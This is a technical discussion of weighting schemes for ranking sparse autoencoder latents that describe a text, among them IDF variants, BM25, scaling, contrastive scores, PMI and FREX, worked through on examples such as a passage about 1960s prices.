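$$b_{\text{dec}} + z_i d_i = (b_{\text{dec}} - c\,d_i) + (z_i + c)\,d_i$$

One can therefore add $c$ to the activation on every text, subtract the same amount from the offset, and get identical reconstructions. An L1 penalty would discourage a large $c$, but BatchTopK has none. Sun and colleagues found dense latents whose directions align with the decoder's offset, which would make this exchange possible. One could compare the 4.94 with the latent's average over all passages to find out how much of it is constant.

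### Real but uninformative

Sun's experiments are good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model, but these latents can still be of little use in describing one passage. Latent 8033 is active in at least 999 of every 1,000 passages, so its activity barely helps identify the 1960s passage. Latent 8983 is much more useful for this because it is active in only about one passage in 600.

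Context-binding latents are a harder case because they may closely follow the main idea of a text. If they do, their activations contain useful information, but the list can't convey it because each latent has the same label for every text. A reader of the casino article would see latent 7541 near the top with a description such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

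## How does inverse document frequency change the list?

Multiplying a passage's activations by inverse document frequency (IDF) moves common latents down the list and rare ones up. The method is more than fifty years old. It comes from document search, which explains some of its effects on lists of latents.

### From index terms to latents

Search systems of the early 1970s described each document by a set of index terms. Specialists treated a term's specificity as part of its meaning, so "beverage" was less specific than "tea" or "cocoa". In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1972) proposed measuring specificity instead by the number of documents to which a term applies. A word with a precise meaning can still be a poor search term if most of the collection contains it. In one of her test collections, the word stem "flow-"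 occurred in 144 of 200 documents.

One could simply delete such words. Spärck Jones tried this on three collections, and searches then missed many more of the relevant documents. In one collection, the largest share of relevant documents that a search could reach fell from 75% to 25%. The trouble is that people phrase their requests in common words. In the collection with "flow-", the average term occurred in 9 documents, but the average term in a request occurred in 31.6. She therefore kept the frequent terms and gave them less weight. For a term that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents, the weight was

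$$f(N) - f(n) + 1,$$

where $f(n)$ is the smallest whole number $m$ for which $2^m$ is at least $n$. In a collection of 200 documents, a term in three of them gets a weight of 7, a term in 90 gets 2, and "flow-" gets 1. This weighting improved search substantially in all three collections.

Her formula is a rounded version of $\log_2(N/n)$ with 1 added. Later versions dropped the rounding and usually the 1, which leaves $\log(N/n)$. According to *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025), Salton and Yang (1973) then multiplied this weight by the number of times the term occurs in the document. For their ranked lists, Park and colleagues replaced that count with a latent's activation.

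Spärck Jones pointed out that inverse document frequency emphasises how well a term distinguishes one document from another more than how well it indicates what a document is about. This matters more for a ranked list of concepts than it did for search, because someone reading the list mostly wants to know what the passage is about.

### IDF as information

The fraction $n/N$ is the probability $P$ that a randomly chosen text activates the latent, so $\log(N/n)$ equals $-\log P$. In information theory, this is the information gained from learning that an event of probability $P$ has happened. Learning that a latent is active on this passage gives one bit of information if half of all passages activate it, about ten bits if one in a thousand does, and none if all do.

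This reading is intuitive, and Robertson says in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that he once argued for something like it but came to think it problematic. One of his objections is that, under this reading, every term in a document carries information, whether or not the searcher asked about it, so the theory gives no reason to score only the terms in the query. That objection has little force for a ranked list, which has no query and scores every active latent.

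Another of his points does apply to ranked lists. The quantity $-\log P$ measures the information in a term's presence, which doesn't justify multiplying by the term's strength. One could justify the multiplication by treating each occurrence of a word as an independent event, but then $P$ would have to be a probability per word position, not per document. An activation of 4.9 also isn't a count of occurrences. So the product of activation and IDF is better understood as a sensible rule of thumb than as an amount of information.

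IDF also ignores overlap between latents, so several near-duplicates can all rank high. Suppose that a latent for 1960s culture activates on one passage in 210, so that seeing it on the list by itself gives a reader 7.7 bits of information. If it activates on half of the passages that activate a latent for 1960s prices, a reader who already knows that the prices latent is active gains only one bit from seeing the culture latent.

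### Three versions of the formula

Researchers who apply IDF to latents use slightly different formulas. In the table, $df$ is the number of texts on which a latent is active, and the last four columns give the weights, in a large corpus, of latents active on different shares of the texts. All logarithms are natural.

| Version | Formula | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | $\ln\frac{N}{1+df}$ | 6.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
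| Okapi | $\ln\frac{N-df+0.5}{df+0.5}$ | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Han and colleagues | $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-df+0.5}{df+0.5}\right)$ | 6.91 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The Okapi version takes its name from the experimental search system for which Robertson and others developed BM25. It comes from a theory of relevance. Let $p$ be the probability that a relevant document contains the term and $q$ the probability that an irrelevant one does. Under some independence assumptions, the best weight for a query term is

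$$\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}.$$

A search system usually doesn't know in advance which documents are relevant, so it can set $p$ to one half. It can estimate $q$ as $df/N$ because nearly all documents are irrelevant to any given query. This gives $\log\frac{N-df}{df}$, and the added halves correct for small samples. Robertson regards this derivation as the real justification for IDF.

The derivation also explains why some weights are negative. It assumes that half of the relevant documents contain the term, so if 90% of all documents contain it, its presence is evidence against relevance. Robertson and Walker attributed this to the fixed value of $p$. They let $p$ rise with the term's frequency, which removes $df$ from the numerator and leaves $\log\frac{N+0.5}{df+0.5}$.

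The formula that Han and colleagues use for images looks like the Okapi one with 1 added inside the logarithm. Putting the two terms over a common denominator turns it into $\ln\frac{N+1}{df+0.5}$, which is almost identical to both the corrected version and Park's. The only visible difference is for a latent active on every text, which gets a tiny negative weight from Park's formula and a tiny positive one from Han's.

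For most latents the choice hardly matters, because the Okapi weight differs from the other two by about $\ln(1 - df/N)$. The difference is 0.002 for a latent active on one text in 600 and 0.18 for one active on a sixth of them. But the Okapi weight is negative for a latent active on more than half the corpus. The more strongly such a latent is active, the lower its score, so it ranks below latents that are not active on the passage at all. Clavié and colleagues print the Okapi version for their latents, many of which are active almost everywhere. Applied as printed, it would count such a latent, when shared by a query and a text, as evidence against the match. Park's or Han's version is safer for a ranked list.

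### The 1960s passage before and after weighting

Park and colleagues publish raw and weighted values for five latents on the passage about prices in the 1960s. The last two columns give the weights and frequencies derived from these values.

| Latent | Raw activation | Weighted score | Weight | Active on about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8033, definitions | 4.943 | 0.00 | 0.001 or less | 999 in 1,000 or more |
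| 8983, benchmarks of 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 6.42 | 1 in 617 |
| 3486, encyclopedic prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 1.77 | 1 in 6 |
| 20216, 1960s–70s culture and fashion | 0.296 | 1.583 | 5.35 | 1 in 210 |
| 21047, income | 0.256 | 1.623 | 6.34 | 1 in 567 |

The two generic latents fall from first and third place among the five to fifth and fourth. The income latent rises from last place to second, narrowly overtaking the fashion latent, which suits a passage whose body is about money. But IDF does little to separate the rare latents from one another. Latent 8983 was 3.5 times as strong as the income latent before weighting and scores 3.6 times as high after it. In this example, nearly all the improvement comes from lowering the two generic latents.

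The logarithm limits the effect of rarity on the ranking. Latent 8983 is about 105 times as rare as latent 3486, but its weight is only 3.6 times as large. Latent 3486 could still have come first with an activation above 3.28.

Park and colleagues don't specify the base of their logarithm. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the order, but it does change the inferred frequencies. With base 10, latent 8983 would be active on only two or three of the 8.8 million passages, which is hard to reconcile with a labelling procedure that uses the 30 passages on which a latent is most active. With base 2, it would be active on one passage in 86, which is consistent with the published numbers. The natural logarithm is the most likely choice because it is the default in most scientific software.

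The comparison covers one passage, and Park and colleagues chose which latents to show. Their SAE activates an average of 32 latents per text. The comparison omits the latents for inflation and salary trends, both in the weighted top five, so their raw activations are unknown. Other latents could have ranked above latent 8983 before weighting. For example, a latent active on 37% of passages has a weight of 1, so it could have had a raw activation of 1.3 and still missed the weighted top five, where the lowest score is 1.35.

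### A generic label that stays on top

IDF doesn't always remove the generic labels. For the query about which pathogen depends on living cells, SimLM ranked an incorrect passage about immune defence near the top. Park's weighted list for that passage begins as follows:

| Label | Latent | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions" | 8306 | 3.86 |
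| "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle" | 8442 | 2.93 |
| "Defining unicellular organisms by single-cell simplicity" | 1322 | 2.93 |
| "Pathogens causing disease in humans via blood" | 8327 | 2.84 |

The first label could fit thousands of passages on any subject, and a reader would learn nothing about immunity from it. Park and colleagues don't give the raw activation, so the latent's score has two possible explanations. If latent 8306 were as common as latent 3486, its activation would need to be about 2.2, high enough to offset a low IDF. If it were active on one passage in 100, an activation of 0.84 would be enough, and the latent would be fairly rare despite its vague label.

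The second possibility follows from how Spärck Jones defined specificity. IDF depends on how often a latent is active, not on how abstract its label is. Latents with more abstract labels are usually active more often, but they don't have to be. The label may also describe this passage better than it seems to, since the passage explains what an organism's ability to defend itself depends on.

An abstract concept may get a high weight because the SAE splits it among several latents. In the same case, the list for the query also contains a latent labelled "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions", but its number is 4166, not 8306. Unless one number is a misprint, the SAE has at least two latents for much the same thing. Suppose that 40% of texts contain some abstract quality. A single latent for it would have a weight of 0.92. If the SAE instead divides the quality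 among ten latents, each active on a different 4% of texts, each latent has a weight of 3.22, even though the quality is no more informative than before.

One remedy would be to group latents with nearly identical labels or similar decoder directions and count the texts on which any member of the group is active. All ten latents in the example would get the weight of 0.92. This requires deciding how similar two latents must be to belong to the same group, and a loose criterion would merge concepts that a reader would want to keep separate.

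### The weight belongs to a corpus

A latent's IDF depends on the reference corpus, the collection of texts in which one counts how often the latent is active, so changing the corpus can reverse the order of a list. For example, a passage about hospital bills might activate a latent for medical treatment at 1.0 and a latent for billing at 0.5. The frequencies below are invented.

| Latent | Activation | Share of general web texts | Score | Share of medical texts | Score |
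|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | 1.0 | 2% | 3.91 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.65 | 2% | 1.96 |

The list ranks medicine highest when inverse document frequency is computed from general web texts, and billing highest when it is computed from medical texts. The first ranking is more useful to someone who has never seen the passage, and the second to someone sorting through a hospital's documents.

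Han and colleagues make the second choice, training one SAE on a broad collection of photographs and then recomputing IDF for each of seven specialised collections, so a latent can have one weight among birds and another among cars. Spärck Jones saw it as a merit that her weights adjust as a collection grows and changes. But this also makes lists harder to compare over time, because the scores of an unchanged passage can change. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which examines classifiers of fake news, computes IDF on its training texts alone and reuses the weights unchanged, so that no information about the test texts leaks into the classifier. Fixing the corpus in this way would also keep ranked lists comparable.

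The weights also depend on the size of the corpus. A latent that is active on one text in 617 will probably not occur in a corpus of 200 texts. Park's formula gives every latent that doesn't occur the same weight, $\ln 200$, or 5.3. A small corpus is therefore enough to identify the generic latents but not to rank the rare ones by rarity. If neither the income latent nor the fashion latent from the 1960s passage occurred in the 200 texts, both would get 5.3, and fashion would rank above income again.

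With a token SAE, the reference texts should also be about as long as the passage. Spärck Jones observed that longer descriptions make every term more frequent. A latent active on a random 1% of tokens has a weight of 2.35 if the reference texts are ten-token sentences, 0.46 if they are 100-token passages and 0.00004 if they are 1,000-token articles. Real activations are clustered, so the weight would fall less, but using whole articles could still remove a useful latent from the list for a short passage.

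### Where to draw the line for "active"

Document frequency also depends on the activation above which a latent counts as active. If a latent exceeds zero on 40% of texts, 0.3 on 10% and 1 on 1%, its weight is 0.92, 2.30 or 4.61, depending on the threshold. IDF treats all activations above the threshold alike, so if the threshold is low, a latent that is faintly active everywhere and strongly active on a few texts gets the same low weight as one that is strongly active everywhere.

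IDF therefore ignores how strongly a latent is active on each text. A latent like 8033 might be far more active than usual on a passage that is a definition and still score zero. One remedy is to count only the texts on which a latent reaches, say, half of its typical top activation, without changing the passage's own activations. The weight would then reflect how rarely the latent is strongly active.

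The weighting fails when too many latents are active. When Han and colleagues raised the number of active latents per image patch to 128, their search results collapsed. They explain that most latents then became active on almost every image, so nearly all the weights approached zero. Small weights alone would not disturb a ranking, which depends only on the ratios between weights, but these ratios become erratic for latents active on nearly every image. A latent active on 99% of images has a weight of 0.010, and one active on 99.9% has a weight of 0.001, so a difference of less than one percentage point, perhaps due to chance, changes the score tenfold.

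### Rare latents with weak activations

The weight that lowers common latents also magnifies small activations of rare ones. Park and colleagues print a weighted list of 21 latents that they gave to human judges. It seems to belong to the set of links mentioned earlier, with questions about a sunburnt forehead, typhoid and other complaints. The top entry, about meanings of "forehead", fits well, and the "definitions" latent is last with 0.00. In between are these:

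| Label | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards" | 1.59 |
| "Geographic and demographic data about Reston" | 1.54 |
| "Descriptive definitions of -oid terms and legal/medical contexts" | 1.44 |
| "Factual biological and ecological information about llamas" | 1.44 |
| "Legal and financial process of property foreclosure" | 1.43 |

The "-oid" latent presumably responds to "typhoid". The one for Reston, a town in Virginia, may respond to the spelling of "Restylane", a cosmetic filler that the links also mention. Nothing in the passage suggests llamas or foreclosure. All five rank above "Acne causes, types, and targeted treatments patterns", which scores 1.15 and is more relevant because it is about skin.

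The raw activations aren't public, but they may well be small. If one passage in 10,000 activates the llama latent, its weight is 9.2, and an activation of only 0.16 would give it a score of 1.44. That activation is lower than any of the five published for the 1960s passage. A latent active on just one passage out of 8.8 million has the highest possible weight, 15.3. With an activation of 0.2, it would score 3.06 and rank second on the list for the 1960s passage.

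Researchers who work with words commonly set a minimum frequency. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* drops terms that occur in fewer than five documents. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which analyses 33,412 incident reports, sets the minimum at 20. It also adds 1 to both counts in the formula to prevent extreme weights for rare terms. This smoothing lowers the weight of a term found in a single report by 0.69, but that of a term found in 20 reports by only 0.05, so it has little effect once the minimum is applied.

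A minimum frequency would help less with latents in a corpus as large as MS MARCO. Requiring a latent to be active in at least 30 passages would still allow weights up to 12.6, and a latent with that weight and an activation of 0.2 would still come second on the 1960s list. Capping the weight works better. With a cap of 6.9, the weight for one passage in 1,000, the same latent would score 1.38 and come fifth.

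To deal with the weak activation itself, which neither remedy does, one can keep only the latents that are reasonably strong on the passage before weighting them. Han's rule of keeping the 16 latents with the largest sums does this for images, but in a text it could drop the name of a rare disease. A gentler rule would compare each activation with the latent's average when active. It would drop a llama latent at a tenth of its usual strength and keep a disease latent at full strength.

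Weighting latents by rarity helps only if the latents are meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which matches mathematical statements across formal proof languages, replaced the SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. With the same IDF weighting, the random dictionary did worse than the model's ordinary dense vectors on every task.

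### When the main subject is a common one

IDF can also remove the concept that a text is about. Spärck Jones's collections show the risk. The most frequent term in the one about information science was "index-". In the collection where "flow-" occurred in 72% of the documents, $\ln(N/n)$ for that term is 0.33, compared with 4.2 for a term found in three documents. A document mainly about flow would have to use "flow-" about 13 times as often as the rarer term for the two to score the same.

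The same would happen in a company's archive of complaints about late deliveries. If every complaint activates a latent for late deliveries, that latent's weight is zero, so its score is zero however strongly it activates. The list for a complaint might then include the product, the courier and the customer's town but not the late delivery. This would mislead anyone who didn't already know what the archive was about.

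Dropping frequent terms entirely makes this problem worse. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* both drop terms that appear in more than 90% of documents. Frequent latents carry some useful information. Search quality on MS MARCO fell by 1.0% when Clavié and colleagues removed the most frequent 1% of their latents, by 4.7% when they removed 5%, and by 8.3% when they removed 10%. As in Spärck Jones's experiments, lowering the weight of frequent items seems better than deleting them.

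A common remedy is to add 1 to the weight. *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026) does this in its analysis of reviews so that terms found in every review keep a positive weight. Spärck Jones's original formula had the same property, which is why "flow-" kept a weight of 1. For a latent, the new score is

$$z_i\,(\mathrm{idf}_i + 1) = z_i\,\mathrm{idf}_i + z_i,$$

or simply the weighted score plus the raw activation. One can therefore work out the effect on the 1960s passage from the published values. Latent 8983 stays first with 6.70, but the "definitions" latent returns to second place with 4.94. The income and fashion latents tie at 1.88, and encyclopedic prose comes last with 1.54.

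Adding 1 therefore restores the generic latent along with any common subject, because the formula uses only how often each latent is active. A broader reference corpus separates them better. Late deliveries are rare in general web text, so the latent for late deliveries would regain a high weight, while a latent active on nearly every kind of explanatory prose would stay near zero. For the complaints archive, one could compute both lists and show the outsider the list based on web text and the employee the list based on the archive.

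## Which other weightings can be used?

Multiplying activation by IDF makes a latent's score proportional to its activation, with a weight that depends only on how many texts activate the latent. Most alternatives change one or both of these properties.

### Letting large activations count for less

A saturating transform gives each further unit of activation a smaller effect. The simplest is the square root. Clavié and colleagues apply it to each latent's summed activation. The square root doesn't change the ranking on its own, but it can when combined with IDF. Suppose two latents have summed activations of 100 and 16 and IDF weights of 1 and 4. Multiplying activation by weight gives scores of 100 and 64, so the first latent ranks higher. Taking the square root of the activations before multiplying gives 10 and 16, so the second ranks higher.

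Squaring every score leaves the order unchanged, and

$$(w_i\sqrt{z_i})^2 = w_i^2\,z_i,$$

so taking the root of the activations has exactly the same effect on a list as squaring the IDF weights. This suits a token SAE with sum pooling, where a latent can build up a huge sum just by being active all through a long text. It makes the problem of weak, rare latents worse, though. The llama latent imagined earlier, with an activation of 0.16 and a weight of 9.2, scores 1.47 without the root and 3.68 with it. On the 1960s passage the income latent would score 3.21, so llamas would rank above income.

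BM25 has a more adjustable form of saturation. For a latent with pooled activation $f_i$ in a text of length $L$, where the average length is $\bar L$, the document's side of the formula is

$$\mathrm{tf}_i = \frac{f_i\,(k_1+1)}{f_i + k_1 K}, \qquad K = 1 - b + b\,\frac{L}{\bar L},$$

and the latent's score is $\mathrm{idf}_i \times \mathrm{tf}_i$. In search, only latents shared with the query count, but a ranked list has no query and can score them all.

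As $f_i$ grows, $\mathrm{tf}_i$ approaches a ceiling of $k_1 + 1$, reaching half of it when $f_i = k_1 K$. With $k_1 = 0$, every active latent gets a value of 1, so the latents are ranked by IDF alone. With a very large $k_1$, they are ranked by activation times IDF.

The right $k_1$ therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Han and colleagues use 1.5, a standard value for word counts. In an image of average length, a latent with activation 1 on 100 of their 729 image patches would have a sum of 100 and a value of 2.46. A latent with the same activation on 50 patches would get 2.43, so with sums this large, strength would hardly affect the ranking. Clavié's group first takes the square root of the sum and then uses a default $k_1$ of 8. This gives 5.0 and 4.2 for the same two latents, which preserves more of the difference.

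The constant $b$ controls how much text length matters. At Clavié's default of 0.7, $K$ is 1.7 for a text of twice the average length and 0.65 for one of half the average length. The halfway point moves from 8 to 13.6 for the longer text and to 5.2 for the shorter one, so a longer text needs more activation for the same score.

$K$ is the same for every latent in a passage, but it can still change their order. Suppose one latent has $f = 10$ and a weight of 2, and another has $f = 4$ and a weight of 3.6. With $k_1 = 8$, they score 10.0 and 10.8 in a text of average length, but 7.6 and 7.4 in one twice as long. Strength therefore matters more relative to rarity as texts get longer. An embedding SAE has no token sums to correct, so $b = 0$ is the natural choice. Han's group measures length by adding up all the activations on an image, so an image is "long" if its latents are strongly active.

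### Measuring a latent against its own range

An activation of 2 may be ordinary for one latent and exceptional for another. Dividing by the highest activation the latent reaches anywhere in the reference corpus puts all latents on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r_i = \frac{z_i}{\max_d z_{d,i}}$$

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) scales an image generator's latents this way before training classifiers on them. In a ranked list, the scaling promotes latents near their peak and demotes barely active ones, such as the llama latent. It doesn't measure rarity, so a generic latent near its usual strength can still rank high, and the scaling works best combined with IDF. A single unusual text can also set the maximum. The average over a latent's top 30 texts would be steadier, and Park's labelling procedure already finds those texts.

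The other common scaling subtracts the latent's mean $m_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_i$:

$$\frac{z_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Standardising removes any constant that an SAE has added to a latent's activation on every text, because the constant raises the mean by the same amount. Dividing by the maximum does not remove the constant, so standardising is the better choice for checking whether 4.94 is unusual for a latent like 8033, the "definitions" latent.

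It matters which texts supply the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of texts, always with strength $\mu$. Over the whole corpus its mean is $p\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\mu\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its standardised activation is

$$\frac{\mu - p\mu}{\mu\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If a latent activates equally strongly on every text where it is active, its standardised score on those texts is 2.2 when it is active on one text in six and 24.8 when it is active on one in 617. Standardising over the whole corpus thus already rewards rarity, and much more steeply than IDF, which gives the rarer latent only 3.6 times the weight. Multiplying by IDF as well would count rarity twice. If the mean and standard deviation come only from texts on which the latent is active, the score measures only how unusually strong the activation is, and one can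 multiply by IDF separately.

### Dropping latents above a cut-off

A hard cut-off gives a weight of 0 to every latent active on more than a chosen share of texts and a weight of 1 to the rest. Its advantage is that the remaining scores are plain activations.

A cut-off of 50% removes "definitions" from the five published latents of the 1960s passage but leaves encyclopedic prose in second place. A cut-off of 10% removes both, leaving benchmarks of 1960, fashion and income, in that order. The IDF list is the same except that income is just ahead of fashion. For a short list, a well-chosen cut-off may work nearly as well as a graded weight.

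It is hard to set a good threshold for when a concept is too common. Martini, Cardillo and De Los Rios (2017), in *Entropic selection of concepts unveils hidden topics in documents corpora*, studied 189,759 physics papers containing about 15,000 named concepts. Experts had tagged some of these concepts as too common to be informative. When Martini et al. plotted the concepts by document frequency and average number of mentions, the tagged ones did not fall in any particular region. They also argue that frequencies vary so widely that they have no typical scale, which makes any fixed threshold arbitrary.

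Ranking latents by activation, without a rarity weight, is still a common default. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE latents, runs a user's text through a model and by default sorts the latents by their highest activation on any token. It later added a search that shows the top latents for each token separately, with more options for filtering and sorting. This helps a user who cares about one word, because the latents on that word are no longer ranked below latents that are strongest on punctuation.

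One can also filter latents by label. When Jiang and colleagues looked for interesting pairs of latents, they ignored those whose labels a language model had identified as describing syntax. To group texts, they kept only latents whose labels resembled a chosen phrase. For 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, they kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". The resulting groups differed in how the solutions were written. For example, some used "First" and "Then", while others used "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time. Such a filter suits a reader who knows which aspect of a passage matters, but it removes relevant latents whose labels are wrong.

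### Contrast with a comparison set

IDF compares a passage with texts in general. Contrastive ranking compares it with texts chosen for the purpose. Jiang's group uses it to find out how one data set differs from several others. If $p_i(A)$ is the share of documents in data set $A$ on which latent $i$ is active, the score is

$$\Delta_i = p_i(\text{target}) - \max_k\, p_i(\text{other}_k).$$

Subtracting the maximum finds what is unique to the target. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of the target's documents, 58% of the documents in one other set, and 5% in each of eight more. Subtracting the maximum gives a score of 2 percentage points. Subtracting the average of the nine other sets would give 49 points, even though the latent is almost as common in one of them as in the target.

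Jiang's group keeps up to 200 latents with a difference of more than 3 points and has a language model rewrite their labels from fresh examples. A language model then condenses these labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judge checks each one against every document.

They applied this to the answers that Grok-4 and nine other leading models of 2025 gave to 1,000 chat prompts. Because all the models answered the same prompts, latents for the prompts' subjects have similar frequencies in every model's answers and mostly cancel out, leaving differences in how the models answer. The main finding was that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguities (by 20 points) and invites further interaction (by 46). In one example, a riddle describes eggs in a carton and asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before the question and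 offered answers for different readings.

These percentages are the judge's counts of answers, not latent frequencies, and the figure for ambiguity is uncertain because it depends on which behaviour counts as clarifying an ambiguity. In the fuller list of hypotheses, Grok-4 scores 45.6 points higher than GPT-5, the next highest model, on asking the user for context. The entries near 20 points are disclaimers about reliability (20.4) and admitting to a misunderstanding (19.3). Grok-4's difference is large in each case.

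A method without an SAE also found the habit of inviting further interaction, with a difference of 46.1 points. It had a language model compare the answers prompt by prompt and then clustered the differences. The SAE's main advantage here was that it used fewer tokens, 3.5 million across the comparisons of several models versus 27.5 million for the other method.

Jiang's formula doesn't carry over directly to one passage. A latent is either active on the passage or not, so its frequency there is 1 or 0, and every active latent scores $1 - \max_k p_i(\text{other}_k)$. That ranks latents by rarity alone and ignores how strongly the passage activates them. A better version compares strengths. Baker, who adapts the score from SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators, compares each latent's share of the total activation. For one passage this becomes

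$$c_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j} - \frac{\bar z_i}{\sum_j \bar z_j},$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the latent's average activation in the comparison set. Using shares prevents a text with high activations overall from scoring high on everything. Baker also computes the averages only over the part of each image that shows the object, so that backgrounds don't affect the ranking. For a text, one could pool over a single paragraph in the same way.

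The ranking depends on the comparison set. The latents for the decade should rank highest when the 1960s passage is compared with other pages about prices, while those for income and inflation should rank highest when it is compared with other pages about the 1960s. Contrast is therefore the natural choice when the reader has a specific question, such as how this complaint differs from last month's.

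Subtracting frequencies favours common latents. A latent that rises from 50% to 54% passes Jiang's threshold of 3 points, while one that rises from 0.1% to 2% does not, even though it has become twenty times as frequent. Finding the second kind of latent requires a ratio of the frequencies.

### Association measures

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of such a ratio. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a latent and a passage, one can treat activation as if it were a count. If $q_i$ is the latent's share of the passage's total activation and $\bar q_i$ is its average share over the corpus, then

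$$\mathrm{PMI}_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{\bar q_i}.$$

If a latent takes up the same share of every text on which it is active, its PMI equals its IDF, $\ln(N/df)$. The two differ when its share varies between texts. For example, a latent that is active on every text has an IDF of zero, but if its average share is 1% and it takes up 20% of this passage, its PMI is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. PMI can therefore pick out a generic latent on the rare passage where that latent is informative.

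PMI alone does not account for the size of a latent's share $q_i$, so faint, rare latents dominate the list. Multiplying by $q_i$ corrects this. The scores $q_i\,\mathrm{PMI}_i$ add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so each latent's score is its contribution to the difference between the passage and the corpus.

PMI also measures the association between two latents. Jiang's group used a normalised PMI to look for strongly associated latents with dissimilar labels. They had considered a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, but it doesn't correct for frequency, so a latent active on 99% of texts seems closely linked to nearly every other latent. In a sample of the data used to fine-tune the language model Tulu-3, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts were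 associated with latents for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase too, even in answer to some coding questions.

The same measure can reduce near-duplicates in a list. In the earlier example of latents for 1960s culture and 1960s prices, the culture latent has an IDF of 7.7 bits and a PMI with the prices latent of 6.7 bits, so it adds one bit once the prices latent is known. One could build the list starting with the top-ranked latent and rescore each candidate given the latents already chosen.

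Martini's group measures genericness without relying on document frequency. They take the documents that mention a concept and look at how the number of mentions varies among them. If $q_c(t)$ is the share of those documents with exactly $t$ mentions, the entropy is

$$S_c = -\sum_t q_c(t)\ln q_c(t).$$

They then calculate the highest entropy possible for a concept with the same average number of mentions and the same average logarithm of that number. Most of the concepts tagged as common were close to this maximum, so a small gap between a concept's entropy and its maximum marks it as generic. This rule classed "Hamiltonian", "statistics" and "luminosity" as generic, which the experts had missed, but not "double pendulum" or "Boyle's law", which the experts had tagged as common.

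The filter made the subjects of the papers easier to separate. After it removed the roughly 20% of concepts with the smallest gaps, a topic model found 24 substantial topics instead of 10, and these still covered 89% of the papers. Removing half the concepts gave 29 topics, but they covered only 29% of the papers.

Latents have continuous activations, so one would first have to sort them into bins, and the result would depend on the bins' width. A concept that occurs exactly once in every document that mentions it also looks generic, however rare it is, because its entropy and its maximum are both zero. This weighting suits a large corpus with a token SAE, where a latent's sums vary widely from text to text.

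### Two scores from topic modelling

A topic model describes each topic by giving every word a probability. The most probable words are often generic ones that top the list for several topics at once, which is much the same problem as with latents. The visualisation tool LDAvis orders words by a score called relevance, which for a passage's latents would be

$$\lambda \ln q_i + (1-\lambda)\ln\frac{q_i}{\bar q_i}.$$

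Relevance ranks latents by activation when $\lambda = 1$ and by PMI when $\lambda = 0$. It gives the same order as $q_i/\bar q_i^{\,1-\lambda}$, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ a latent with a hundredth of another's average share gets ten times the weight. Relevance is useful in an interactive tool, where a reader can move $\lambda$ and watch the list change.

FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity, combines ranks. Let $R_i$ be the share of latents that are no stronger than latent $i$ on the passage, and $E_i$ the share that are no more exclusive to it, meaning that their ratio $q/\bar q$ is no higher. The score is a weighted harmonic mean:

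$$\mathrm{FREX}_i = \left(\frac{\omega}{E_i} + \frac{1-\omega}{R_i}\right)^{-1}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. With $\omega = 0.5$, a latent with the highest exclusivity but a strength rank of only 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55. FREX therefore lowers the ranking of both generic latents and weak, rare ones. But it uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences between latents, and the ranks are coarse when the list is short.

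### The weightings on one example

Suppose a news story about a bridge that closed after an inspection activates four latents. All the numbers are invented.

| Latent | Activation | Active on | Highest activation | Average, whole corpus | Average, other road stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 6 | 90% | 8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Roads | 4 | 10% | 8 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Bridges | 2 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
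| Llamas | 0.3 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.0003 | 0 |

A good general list would put bridges and roads above the other two. Activation times IDF, BM25, scaling by the maximum with IDF, and share times PMI all do this. The square root lifts llamas above roads, and PMI alone puts llamas first. Contrasting the text with other road stories moves roads to the bottom, which is right for a reader who already knows the story is about roads. FREX ties the latents in pairs because the two rankings it combines are exact opposites here. The PMI, relevance and FREX rows assume that activations on an average text also add up to 12.3. The entropy filter has no row because it needs each latent's full distribution over the corpus.

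| Weighting | News | Roads | Bridges | Llamas | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | News, roads, bridges, llamas |
| Activation × IDF | 0.63 | 9.21 | 10.60 | 2.76 | Bridges, roads, llamas, news |
| Square root × IDF | 0.26 | 4.61 | 7.49 | 5.04 | Bridges, llamas, roads, news |
| BM25, $k_1 = 1.5$, average length | 0.21 | 4.19 | 7.57 | 3.84 | Bridges, roads, llamas, news |
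| Activation ÷ own maximum | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.06 | Bridges, news, roads, llamas |
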